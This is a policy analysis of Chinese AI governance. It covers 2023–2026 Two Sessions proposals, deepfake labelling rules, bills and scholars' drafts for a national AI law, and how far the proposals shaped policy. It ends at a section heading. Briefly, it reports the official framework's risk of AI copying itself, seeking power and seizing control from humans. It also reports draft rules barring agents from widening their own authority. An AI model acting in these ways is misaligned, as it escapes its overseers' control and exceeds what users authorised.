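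Besides harmful content, the requirements cover unreliability in sensitive uses such as psychological counselling and critical infrastructure, which fits Zhou's later view that ordinary hallucinations deserve more tolerance. The newsletter left open whether future versions would test for loss of control. Zhou's proposal was somewhat broader on the technical side than the document that preceded it, since he was also concerned about attacks on networks and data. On controllability, he had raised a danger that the requirements left out, but did not suggest how to test for it.

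The next official document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), covered all four dangers. It appeared that September as a non-binding guide for developers, companies and government bodies. It lists 26 risks, including unreliable output, false information and the use of AI to find vulnerabilities and write malicious code. The last is that AI may become uncontrollable, with a system acquiring outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying "to seize control from humans". This is far more explicit than anything in the reports of Zhou's proposal six months earlier.

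Zhou's proposal came before the framework, but there is little reason to think it inspired it. TC260 presents the framework as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023 and which already said that AI should remain under human control. Zhou and the committee probably drew on the same official language.

The framework had recommended similar protection six months before Qi proposed his firewall in March 2025. It advised operators to prevent interference with a model while it is running and to ensure that any sensitive data in the model's output complies with the law. Qi's sandbox proposal overlapped less with the framework. Zhou asked for tolerance of hallucination, whereas the framework treats it as a risk to reduce.

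TC260 issued a second version in September 2025, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles, and a third in September 2026. Qi warned of the same danger in March 2026, half a year after the second version. By then, a CPPCC member could say that AI might escape human control without departing from the official position. Qi may well have believed his warning, and the OpenClaw incident had given him a new reason to.

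The 2024 framework also recommended that AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity be registered, with safety protection from design through maintenance, but it didn't specify the threshold. As security experts in the CPPCC, Zhou and Qi could have proposed a number, a list of tests for systems that exceed it, and an agency to run them. Neither has done so in any reported proposal.

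## The 2025 proposals against deepfakes and the rules on labelling AI content

More people at the Two Sessions have asked the state to act against AI fakes than against uncontrollable AI. In March 2025 at least eight deputies and members publicly asked for measures against face-swapping, voice cloning, fake news or AI fraud. Within two weeks the government published national rules on labelling AI-generated content, but officials had nearly finished them before the session opened.

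### Lei Jun's single-issue law

Lei Jun, an NPC deputy, founded Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars. During the National Day holiday in October 2024, people cloned his voice for videos in which he seemed to complain about traffic jams and use vulgar insults. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports that the videos drew more than 120 million views. "I am one of the primary victims myself," he is quoted as saying in TMTPost's *Xiaomi CEO Calls for Legislation to Tackle AI Face-Swapping and Voice-Cloning Issues* (2025).

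Xiaomi released Lei's suggestion on 4 March 2025 with four others, on self-driving cars, connected electric cars, AI devices and number plate design. Laoyaoba (2025), a Chinese technology news site, printed all five in full, which is rare for an NPC suggestion. Lei listed the harms as violations of people's rights over their own image and personal data, fraud, and damage to reputations so extensive that it may be impossible to repair. He thought fakes were hard to police because anyone can find the raw material, the tools need little skill and the culprits hide easily.

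China already had rules on generative AI and on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar techniques. Lei objected that they ranked too low in the legal order, consisted mostly of principles and left ministries with overlapping duties. Victims therefore had to rely on scattered provisions on privacy, likeness and reputation. He wanted a dedicated law with red lines for face-swapping and voice cloning, better rules of evidence for victims, and heavier criminal penalties for crimes committed with AI. He didn't say where the red lines should be or what a victim should have to prove. The second omission is more serious, because someone whose voice appears in an anonymous video often can't show who made it.

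Lei also wanted platforms to develop tools for detecting fakes and to improve their review, complaint and emergency procedures. He thought banks and telephone companies should help too. Finally, he asked for public education, especially for teenagers and old people, including tips on spotting the flaws in a fake, though such tips go out of date as fakes improve.

He asked for something stronger than labels. He knew that the government's labelling measures were coming, since he noted in his text that the draft had already been through public consultation.

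### The other proposers

Li Dongsheng, an NPC deputy who chairs the electronics company TCL, was worried about deepfake fraud. According to Fu, he wanted the state to issue its labelling rules faster, along with technical standards to make the labels effective. Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025) reports that he also wanted platforms to require users to label fake video and audio when posting it. He asked for clear penalties for AI services that failed to label their output, but suggested that the state announce them early and apply them later so that companies could prepare.

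Zhong Zheng, an NPC deputy and the chief financial officer of the appliance maker Midea, said that fake celebrities and experts in advertisements were persuading consumers to buy things they didn't need. She suggested compulsory warnings on AI videos, checks by both software and people, and changes to the Copyright Law to protect original work and privacy. At a later session, apparently in 2026, she asked for closer management of AI avatars that sell goods in livestreams, according to Deep News' *CFO of Midea Group Proposes Stricter Oversight for AI Avatar Livestreams*.

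Several CPPCC members focused on false information. Enzat Tohti (Global Times' spelling), a member from Xinjiang, called for quick legislation, stronger regulation and more accountability for platforms. Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025) illustrates the problem with an AI image of a boy buried in rubble, which spread after an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025. According to The World of Chinese's *Viral Two Sessions Proposals of 2025* (2025), Gan Huatian, a professor at West China Hospital, proposed screening data more strictly and using blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared record, to trace the sources of false information.

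Yao and colleagues report that the actor Jin Dong, who had a complaint like Lei's, asked for industry rules on AI applications after swindlers used AI images of him to defraud his fans. Headlines collected in OECD's *Chinese Lawmakers Urge Stronger Measures Against AI-Generated Misinformation* (2025) mention two more members. Li Xiaoxuan, from a private education association, wanted swift and heavy punishment for AI crime, and the actress Zhang Kaili wanted a crackdown on AI-altered versions of classic films and television.

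These three business leaders had less to gain from their requests than Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong did. TCL and Midea use AI heavily, and Wang (2025) reports in *TCL, Midea Executives Propose Stricter AI Rules to Combat Deepfakes* that AI saved Midea nearly four million working hours in 2024. But most of the duties the three leaders proposed would fall on social media platforms and AI services, and so would put little burden on their own companies. Xiaomi was a partial exception because it runs an app store, and the labelling rules give app stores some duties.

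### How the labels work

The labelling measures require two kinds of label. AI services must add visible labels, which people can see or hear, to output that might mislead the public, such as chatbot replies, cloned voices and swapped faces. Hidden labels go in each generated file's metadata, the descriptive information that software reads.

The mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025 specifies how AI content must be labelled. A label on a picture must contain the word "AI" or its Chinese equivalent and a word for "generated" or "synthetic", in letters at least 5 per cent of the length of the picture's shortest side. A label on a video must appear in the opening frames for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". The hidden label records who generated the content and a unique number for it, and later the platform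 that distributed it.

Platforms must check what users upload. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers. If only the user declares it, the platform adds a notice that the content may be AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and, if so, check their labelling materials. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so.

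The measures also make a large exception for users who ask an AI service for a file without a visible label. The service may agree if its contract makes the user responsible for labelling and it keeps records for at least six months. This is convenient for film studios, but it trusts users to label the files themselves, including those who intend to deceive. Watermarks inside the picture or sound are harder to remove than metadata, but they are optional because the regulator thought they were technically difficult or might cost companies too much.

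Labels would therefore have given Lei only some of the protection he wanted. They can warn viewers that a video of him is fake and help the police find its origin, but they don't compensate him. And when a fraudster runs a model at home and telephones a victim, no platform checks the call for a label.

### The rules came first

The deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, already required labels. In August 2023 TC260 published a technical guide with visible and hidden labels much like the later ones, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released its draft measures on 14 September 2024 and took comments for a month, according to *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (Xinhua, 2024). A draft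 of the mandatory standard came out at the same time.

The state issued the final standard on 28 February 2025, four days before the CPPCC opened. The standard refers to the measures by their full title and gives its starting date as 1 September, the date the measures later took effect. The CAC and three other agencies signed the measures on 7 March, three days after Xiaomi released Lei's suggestion, and published them on 14 March, three days after the NPC session closed.

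Three days is very little time for four agencies to take up a new idea and agree on a text. The NPC did not formally hand that year's suggestions to ministries until 26 March. The rules were finished by then, so any ministry replying to Li Dongsheng could send them to him.

The similarity in content is also easy to explain. Proposers and regulators had seen the same scandals, and anyone preparing a proposal that winter could read the government's draft, as Lei evidently had. Deputies may even have got the ideas from ministries, through the briefings they receive before a session.

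A provision that matches a proposal and appears in the final text but not in the draft would be better evidence of influence. Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) found that "very little" had changed between the two. The comparison below uses the final text and the account of the draft in Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*.

| Request in March 2025 | Before the session | Final measures |
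|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI content (Li, Zhong) | In the draft | Included |
| Users must declare AI content (Li) | In the draft | Included |
| Technical standard for labels (Li) | Issued on 28 February | In force with the measures |
| Time for companies to prepare (Li) | Standard already set for 1 September | Nearly six months |
| Specific penalties for not labelling (Li) | Not in the draft | Not included |
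| Tracing false content by blockchain (Gan) | Tracing by metadata in the draft | Metadata, no blockchain |
| Single-issue law, evidence rules, heavier sentences (Lei) | Not in the draft | Not included |
| Changes to the Copyright Law (Zhong) | Not in the draft | Not included |

Everything the proposers got was already planned, and none of their additions made it into the measures. For penalties, both the draft and the final measures refer officials to existing laws and rules. Other things did change. Three more agencies joined the CAC in issuing the final text, which drops the draft's separate exclusion for organisations that don't serve the public, though the older rules it relies on may have much the same effect. Neither change matches a reported request. Lei had complained about overlapping responsibilities, but the measures only require the various authorities to act "according to their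 duties".

The new labelling measures did the least to meet Lei's main request. He had said that the existing rules ranked too low, but the CAC described the measures as a "normative document", which ranks below the ministry rules he was complaining about. Lü Hongbing, a lawyer in the CPPCC, made a more modest proposal that spring. He thought legislation was too slow for AI and suggested administrative regulations, which the State Council issues and which rank below laws but above ministry rules. The labelling measures rank below administrative regulations too.

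The proposals may still have been useful to the regulator. Public support from well-known manufacturers makes it harder for platforms to argue that a rule is bad for business, and Lei's fame brought the subject attention beyond compliance departments. The CAC's press statement, reprinted by zgm.cn (2025), said that society had widely called for faster dedicated legislation, stronger technical supervision and firmer platform responsibility. Tohti had asked for nearly the same things in the same order. The CAC may have had the session in mind, but these are stock phrases in Chinese regulation, and the statement names no deputy or member.

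The consultation in autumn 2024 was a better opportunity to influence the details. Xiaomi or TCL may have sent comments then, and a proposal from the March 2024 session could have reached the drafters before they published anything. A fair search for influence would have to start with any such comments or proposals.

### Enforcement since September 2025

On 1 September 2025, the day the measures took effect, six major Chinese social media platforms announced labelling functions, according to PwC. Creators had to declare AI content, and the platforms would detect and label any that creators had not declared. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, already required creators to label AI content before the CAC published its draft, according to TechNode's *China drafts national law on labeling AI-generated content* (2024).

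The authorities also had other means of punishing people who spread fakes. In March 2025 a man named Xu used an AI writing tool to invent a story about a celebrity who had gambled away a fortune. Geopolitechs reports that he received eight days' detention. The police announced the penalty on 14 March, the day the CAC published the measures and almost six months before they took effect. The CAC also runs regular clean-up campaigns called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), and announced the 2025 series in February, according to Linklaters' *China dual track AIGC labelling and latest AI regulatory development*.

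Platforms' announcements don't show how many unlabelled fakes still circulate, and there are signs that the problem has continued. In March 2026 Zong Qiang of China Telecom was again asking for legislation against AI fraud. That September, researchers at Fudan University described deepfakes as a growing danger that regulators still found difficult, in an article for a Xinhua think tank covered in Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026). The closest thing so far to the law Lei proposed is a July 2026 draft law on cyberbullying. It covers abuse with AI and would make platforms verify users' identities before they post, according to GigaLaw's *China Releases Draft Law Targeting Cyberbullying, AI-Enabled Abuse*.

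### Why fakes drew more proposers than loss of control

AI fakes had well-known victims, including Lei in the NPC and Jin in the CPPCC. A deputy could describe a cheated pensioner or an invented earthquake victim to a reporter in one sentence. In March 2025 nobody could point to a comparable victim of an AI that had escaped human control, so a proposer would have had to explain both the danger and why it deserved attention before it happened.

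Remedies for deepfakes were also easier to propose, because a hospital professor or an actor can ask for labels and punishments without knowing how a model works. A useful proposal on loss of control takes more technical knowledge, and even Zhou and Qi offered no tests for that risk.

Proposers probably also favoured labels because they were politically safe. The government had already declared AI fakes a problem and published its preferred solution, so a proposer who asked for labels was agreeing with it. Regulators had their own reason to welcome such requests. Trivium China attributes their emphasis on tracing AI content to a fear that such content will break censorship rules, and a hidden label can trace a political video to its source as well as a fraudulent one. Limits on the most advanced models would not have helped regulators trace content, and they could have slowed an industry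 that the government was trying to speed up.

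## Bills asking for a national AI law

Deputies submitted bills asking for a general AI law at every session from 2023 to 2026. Unlike a suggestion, which Lei Jun used to ask for his deepfake law, a bill obliges a committee of the legislature to report back. By early December 2026, China had neither passed a general AI law nor published an official draft. Even so, the replies to these bills reveal more about the government's plans than most of what founders tell reporters in March.

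### The 2024 bill on state secrets and espionage

Fang Yan, a lawyer from Shaanxi province, and other deputies submitted the best-documented of these bills in March 2024. According to Changhao Wei's summary, which is based on the committee's report, the sponsors wanted a law to regulate how people develop and use AI, and above all to strengthen the protection of state secrets and prevent espionage that relies on AI. The summary gives no examples, but an official might paste a classified document into a chatbot, or a foreign intelligence service might use a model to piece together a secret from thousands of harmless public records. The summary mentions no danger from an AI system acting by itself.

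A general AI law is an indirect way to protect secrets. China had revised its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 and its State Secrets Law about a week before the 2024 session, and deputies who cared only about secrets could have asked for AI clauses in those laws. Perhaps the sponsors wanted an AI law for other reasons and chose the argument that ministries would find hardest to reject.

The Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee received the bill and replied at the end of the year. It noted that legislation on the "healthy development of AI" was already in two official plans. It also disclosed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting of an AI law and had drawn up a "framework draft", presumably an outline of the chapters and main provisions. The committee said it was doing its own research and would urge the drafters to work faster.

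Press coverage of the Two Sessions rarely includes this kind of information. A year later, for example, *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025) quoted Zhang Yi, a CPPCC member and a partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, as saying that legislation should regulate AI and balance development with security. The quote shows what Zhang thought, or at least what he was willing to say in public, but he had no duty to find out whether anyone was writing such a law. The committee had to ask the ministries and answer in public, and it had no product to sell. Its reply names the ministry responsible and describes a text, and the ministry could have disputed either point if it was wrong.

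The reply is limited evidence, because a committee likes to show that deputies' bills lead somewhere, and a "framework draft" could be ten pages or a hundred. Going by Wei's summaries of other replies from 2024, the AI reply was much more favorable than the one on a chips law, which was a polite refusal, but showed less commitment than the one on a law to promote the digital economy. For that law, the committee in charge had formed a drafting team with 18 other agencies and hoped to submit a text "as soon as possible".

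Even a finished draft can go years without becoming law. The public security ministry published a draft law on detention centres in 2017, and the government still listed it as in preparation in 2026.

### The bills of 2023, 2025 and 2026

The same committee had answered the 2023 bill with its stock phrase about waiting until conditions are ripe.

The 2025 bill seems to have had quite different aims from Fang's. The Standing Committee announced it on 17 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025). Its summary says the proposed law would support innovation with state funding and favourable financial policies. The database files the bill under design and testing standards, so it may also have contained some safety requirements, but money for developers comes first in the description.

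One group of deputies asked for a law to guard secrets, and another asked for one that would help pay for research. Both would count as support for "an AI law" in a news report, so the number of AI law bills does not show how many deputies want to restrict AI.

*Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao Wei's February 2026 review of the committee's 2025 replies, leaves out the AI law because it was a recurring request on which the replies gave no meaningful update. The committee may have made no progress since revealing the framework draft a year earlier, or it may have chosen not to report any.

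Deputies asked for an AI law again in March 2026. According to Xinhua's November *Roundup* (2026), the Standing Committee adopted reports on the year's proposals on 6 November. The *Roundup* does not describe the reports' recommendations. At the same meeting, the committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, but it did not pass an AI law.

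### From an "AI law" to "healthy development"

In June 2023, the government announced in the State Council's annual legislative plan that it intended to draft an AI law. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a discussion among specialists at a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes the announcement as quiet. The first bill and the peak of excitement over ChatGPT had both come three months earlier, and either could have prompted the government to act.

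Since then the law has appeared on several kinds of agenda, which carry different weight. The Standing Committee sorts projects in its five-year plan by readiness, and "research projects" are the least ready. In its annual plan, it separates bills due for review that year from "backup projects", which Wei says most likely won't come up for review that year.

| Date | Document or occasion | Status of AI legislation |
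|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council legislative plan | Government will work towards an AI law |
| September 2023 | Standing Committee five-year plan | Research project |
| 2024 | Standing Committee annual plan | Backup project |
| March 2025 | Standing Committee work report | "Research", with five other new fields |
| March 2026 | Standing Committee work report | "Research", in a sentence of its own |
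| May 2026 | Standing Committee annual plan | Backup project |
| May 2026 | State Council legislative plan | In the preface, but in neither list of draft laws |
| November 2026 | Press conference of the economic planning agency | Officials will speed it up; no date |

The proposed national AI law hardly advanced in the legislature between 2024 and 2026. In March 2025, when the Standing Committee promised only more research, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) concluded that an overarching law "appears distant". The project's name also changed. Chambers, a legal publisher, notes in a guide to Chinese AI regulation that earlier plans were for a comprehensive, standalone law, while later work turned towards promoting AI's healthy development. That could still mean a single law with a friendlier title or several smaller laws, and the vagueness lets the drafters postpone the choice.

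The State Council's 2026 legislative plan uses stronger language on AI than the National People's Congress plan. Both were published on 11 May. The Standing Committee's leaders had approved the Congress's plan in principle in December 2025 and revised it on 20 April. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes that plan's line on AI, under which the parties concerned should lose no time in research and drafting, and the committee will schedule a review as circumstances allow. In its own plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI.

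The State Council's promise on AI legislation appears in the preface to its 2026 work plan. *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), a translation in China IP Law Update, lists 14 draft laws that the government meant to send to the legislature that year, each with a named drafting agency, and another 28 that it was preparing. The lists include laws on blood donation, pharmacists and mine safety, but none on AI. An AI law therefore lacks even the loose deadline that the first list sets for its drafters.

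Officials nonetheless became more definite during the year. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on legislation for AI and for drones and other low-flying aircraft, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, said the agency would speed up the legislative process for what he called the "AI law", TMTPost reported. Wang Ruomeng, an official in the agency's high-technology department, went further on 3 November, promising faster work on "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation to serve as the main pillars of a wider system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Other rules would deal with data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and safety standards would cover the whole life of an AI system.

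Neither official gave a date for a draft. In 2024 the science ministry was in charge of the drafting. The planning commission, which runs much of China's AI policy, may have since taken over the law, or its officials may have spoken about it only because they were the ones holding press conferences.

Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, a post on a translation blog, reports, based on an answer from ChatGPT, that the NPC will discuss a draft AI law in 2027 and pass it then or in 2028. The question put to ChatGPT already assumed that the NPC would pass an AI law the next year, so the answer is no evidence for the date. The guess isn't absurd, since the present NPC's term ends in 2028 and drafters often try to finish before a term closes. The Standing Committee's plan for 2027 will be a better indication. If AI moves from the backup projects to the bills due for review, a draft is probably close.

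### What scholars have put in their own drafts

Two groups of legal scholars published complete drafts of an AI law while the official draft stayed unpublished. The scholars' drafts have no legal force, but they show which provisions Chinese specialists, some of whom advise the government, thought acceptable enough to propose under their own names.

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state's main institution for social science and law, issued its model law in August 2023. Concordia AI organised the English version, DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). The model law centres on a negative list of risky kinds of AI. Anyone planning to work on a listed kind would first need the regulator's approval, while other AI work would not need approval. The law would also create a new government agency for AI.

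The second draft appeared on 16 March 2024, five days after that year's NPC session closed. Its lead author was Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law who also sat on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. AI Safety in China compares the two drafts and finds Zhang's more favourable to development. Zhang's draft has no negative list, creates no new agency, and exempts free open-source models from the law.

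Zhang's draft creates a category of "critical AI systems", which developers or providers must register with the government and test for safety and security every year. The category covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that greatly affects people's lives or freedom, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. The draft doesn't set that level, and TC260's framework that September didn't set one either.

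Article 94 defines AGI (通用人工智能) as a system with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in several fields. Unlike many Western definitions, it does not use human intelligence as the standard. A large model already on sale in 2024 might well have met this definition, so the article avoids the question of when AGI will arrive. Article 77 would require developers of such systems to ensure their safety through "value alignment" (making a system's behaviour fit human values) and to report regular safety or security reviews to the government.

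These two articles address the problem of uncontrolled AI more directly than any of the reported requests in Fang's bill. They are also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a company filed its review on time but has no agreed test for whether a model's values are aligned. Until there is one, the duty to report probably matters more than the duty to align, because it at least lets the government know who is building what.

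The exemption for open-source models is the larger weakness. In July 2026 Jiang praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for releasing open models with around a trillion parameters, and said people worldwide had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. If these models counted as free and open-source, Zhang's draft would not apply to them, however capable they were. The exemption was more defensible in early 2024, when open models were well behind the best closed ones. A law could keep most of the exemption's benefit by exempting small open models and applying the safety duties above a threshold.

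Scholars have continued to revise their drafts of an AI law. The CASS model law has reached version 4.0, and Nanjing University has its own draft. Zhejiang University released version 2.0 of another on 7 November 2026, with detailed rules for AI agents. According to Cowhig's translation of a news report, the person who gives an agent a task must be able to set the purpose, the limits of the agent's authority, how long that authority lasts and whether the agent may pass work to another agent. If the task changes, the agent needs new permission. It may not widen its own authority by reinterpreting the task or calling on other tools. For example, Li Wenlong, who helped write the draft, says an AI asked to compare prices at two restaurants may not then place an order or pay.

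This is the legal counterpart of the software limits on agents' permissions that Qi Xiangdong asked for. The Zhejiang draft also deals with who pays if the limits fail. These are the easiest of the three drafts' control provisions to apply, because a court can compare what the user authorised with what the agent did.

### Adding AI to existing laws

The legislature has meanwhile added AI to laws it was revising for other reasons. The main example is the 2016 Cybersecurity Law. The Standing Committee scheduled its revision for review in 2025, when AI legislation was only a subject for research. At a briefing that October, spokesman Wang Xiang announced that the draft amendment would include new provisions on the safe and sound development of AI (Xinhua, *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development*, 2025). The committee passed the amendment within days, and it took effect on 1 January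 2026.

The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that it sets no detailed duties for companies. Article 20 matters because it gives AI governance a basis in national law, on which regulators can build more specific rules.

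The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law goes into more depth. The draft that legislators discussed in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's August *Roundup* (2026). Such rules are easier to write for cars because the law already covers drivers, licences and accidents, so the drafters mainly have to decide what changes when the driver is a computer.

In March 2026, AI Safety in China expected lawmakers to add more AI clauses to other bills, and thought this likelier than an early comprehensive law. So far the forecast has held. The method suits a legislature with a crowded agenda, since a clause in a bill already scheduled doesn't need its own slot. The drawback for anyone worried about advanced AI is that the dangers have to fit whichever laws are due for revision.

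### One general law or many smaller ones

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, set out the argument for waiting in the Legal Daily interview of July 2026. Because AI has many uses and industries differ widely, rules for each field can be more precise, while a law that tries to cover all of them is likely to end up as empty principles. Zhi thinks China has done well with short, quick measures on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and the abuse of facial recognition. Court cases and local laws can provide experience in the meantime. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) likewise describes local AI legislation as scouting the way for national safety rules.

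Zhi would write a general law once legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how existing rules work in practice. The last two conditions are reasonable, but the first could postpone the law indefinitely, because the technology keeps changing and legislators may never be able to say they understand it. Regulators made a similar argument in 2025 against a bill on the low-altitude economy, saying the sector was still moving from trial use to regulated growth and had no mature foreign model to learn from. The argument was more persuasive for delivery drones than it is for AI, because people can ground drones if something goes wrong.

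Some of Zhi's own goals support the case for a general law. Within three to five years, he wants algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment to be based on legal instruments that rank above ministry rules, so that they carry more authority. Ministry rules can create only light penalties, such as warnings and limited fines, and a large company may treat a limited fine as a cost of doing business. Lei had complained about the low rank of the deepfake rules for much the same reason. Zhi also wants a clear division of liability between those who develop, provide and use AI. Victims need this most when an agent built by one company runs on another company's platform and harms someone who never dealt with either.

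In the same interview, Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, suggested a general law that would identify the values and interests the whole industry must take seriously, and settle which authority decides what and by which procedure. It would not try to regulate every use. This answers part of Zhi's objection, because a law about who decides can be precise even if the technology changes. Settling this would matter in China, where the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the planning commission all claim authority over AI. Those agencies would first have to agree on how to divide that authority, which may be one reason the law is late.

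Piecemeal amendments can also produce empty principles. Article 20, for example, came from an amendment and is very general. How specific a rule is depends more on what its drafters can agree on than on the kind of law it appears in.

Piecemeal legislation works best for harms within one industry, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a program misreading a medical scan, because a ministry already supervises that industry. The risk of a model escaping its operators' control is not specific to any industry, so requirements to register and test the most capable models would have to come from a general law or from new rules written for those models. But both Zhi and Dai want legislation to leave room for trial and error, and Zhi would put support for innovation first. A general law along these lines could well have more articles on data, computing power and research funding than on controlling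 advanced AI.

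## Whether the proposals reached national policy

China's leaders have since done a lot of what the scientists and founders asked for. The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, supports domestic chips and provides for a system to monitor AI risks. But officials read the same news as the proposers and had often begun work on a policy before anyone asked for it in March, so a match between a proposal and a policy is not enough to show that the proposal influenced the policy.

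Four tests help to tell influence from coincidence. First, the proposal must come before officials finished drafting the policy, which can be months before publication. Second, the two texts should share something distinctive, such as a number, an unusual phrase or a mechanism that few other people wanted. Promises to support AI innovation are not distinctive, because they appear in thousands of Chinese documents. Third, an official reply or report should name the proposal as a source. Fourth, no other explanation, such as a speech by Xi Jinping or a foreign event, should account for the policy better.

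Shared wording can be weak evidence that scientists influenced national policy, even when the timing fits and the phrase is fairly distinctive. In April 2025 Xi said that AI could be a "global public good", which no Chinese official statement had called it before. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in a DigiChina forum, traced the phrase to the Venice Statement, which Chinese and Western scientists had signed at a meeting on AI safety in 2024. But Xi had already used the phrase for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, so it need not have come from the scientists.

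### What official replies can prove

The state credits deputies and members collectively for their contributions to policy. By the State Council's count, its departments took up more than 4,700 of their ideas in 2023 and issued more than 2,000 related policy measures. Premier Li Qiang told the NPC in his *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026) that the government had "handled with careful attention" the submissions of deputies and members. Neither statement links a specific idea to a specific measure, and a ministry can count measures it would have issued anyway.

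Replies to individual submissions are more useful. The best-documented one on AI, the NPC committee's reply to Fang Yan's 2024 bill, shows that the science ministry was already drafting an AI law, so the bill's sponsors did not give the ministry the idea, though they may have sped up the drafting.

When ministries answer suggestions and CPPCC proposals, they tend to list what they have already done in the field and then promise to consider the idea. The list is more useful than the promise because it helps show when a policy began. A reply to Liu Qingfeng's request for an AGI plan would be good evidence of influence if it announced a measure that the ministry had not planned before March 2024 and linked it to the request, but polite agreement alone would be very weak evidence.

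Politburo statements and Five-Year Plans don't normally name the people whose ideas went into them. Any argument that the proposals influenced the most important wording on AGI and safety therefore has to rest mainly on timing, similar phrasing and how well other explanations fit.

### The Politburo's line on AGI in April 2023

On 28 April 2023, less than eight weeks after Zhu Songchun proposed an AGI programme like the atomic bomb project, the Politburo, made up of the Communist Party's 24 top officials, held one of its regular meetings on the economy. The summary published by state media, known as a readout, included a line on AGI: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (Heide, 2023) translates the first part as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". The rest is about creating an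 ecosystem for innovation and preventing risks.

Of the AGI proposals, Zhu's has the strongest case for influence, based on its timing. He had said he hoped to get the country's attention, and 重视 means "to pay attention to." The term AGI was also still unusual at this level. Heide found that the 2017 national AI plan and later documents rarely mentioned general systems, and that no Politburo readout had promoted them before.

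The Politburo's sentence otherwise differs from Zhu's proposal. Zhu wanted AGI to have the same rank as Two Bombs, One Satellite, with state-planned clusters under domestic control. The Politburo's phrase "innovation ecosystem" suggests many companies and laboratories working with official encouragement, which is very different from a weapons project. The Politburo also devoted a third of its sentence to risk, whereas the press account of Zhu's proposal did not discuss the dangers of AGI itself.

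Economic Daily, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policy, then defined AGI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". The first two qualities are close to two features of Zhu's definition. Economic Daily left out the most distinctive part of his definition, the requirement that an AGI act on its own values.

ChatGPT's sudden popularity is also a very strong rival explanation for the Politburo's statement. SCMP's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* presented the statement against that background, and Zhu himself had cited the chatbot's popularity as a reason for urgency. Officials in April 2023 hardly needed a CPPCC member to point it out. The formal process for CPPCC proposals would probably also have been too slow to influence the statement.

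Zhu had quicker ways to reach officials than a CPPCC proposal. He had already presented his AGI project to high-level state bodies and, according to BIGAI's brochure, had returned to China as a "strategic scientist" in AI. If his ideas reached the Politburo, they probably did so through these contacts, with the proposal as their public version.

Zhu's influence is easier to see in the policies of Beijing's city government, which issued its AGI measures within weeks of the Politburo meeting. Heide describes a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise computing, and another, with nine founding members, to supply training data. Both were for developers of large models, but the measures also left room for BIGAI's approach. In 2024 the city's annual work report mentioned Zhu's virtual child, Tong Tong. Because the city funds BIGAI, its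 officials would probably listen to Zhu, the institute's director, whether or not he sat in the CPPCC.

### AGI disappears from national documents

National leaders did not build on the April 2023 line. The 2024 Government Work Report introduced the AI Plus initiative but didn't mention AGI or large models, as AI Safety in China noted in the issue that covered Liu's call for an AGI plan. The premier's staff write the report before the session opens, so the 2025 report is a fairer test of Liu's influence than the 2024 one. It added large models, embodied AI, and phones and computers with built-in AI, but still left out AGI.

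The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, its first on the subject since 2018. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) notes that the readout avoided mentioning AGI or even generative AI. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist who has rarely discussed large models in public. In the DigiChina forum, the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China's leaders think they can win the competition with the United States through AI adoption, and that they therefore chose to widen access to computing power and data rather than back "handpicked AGI champions". Zhang Yunquan had asked for nearly the opposite in 2024.

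### AGI in the Five-Year Plan

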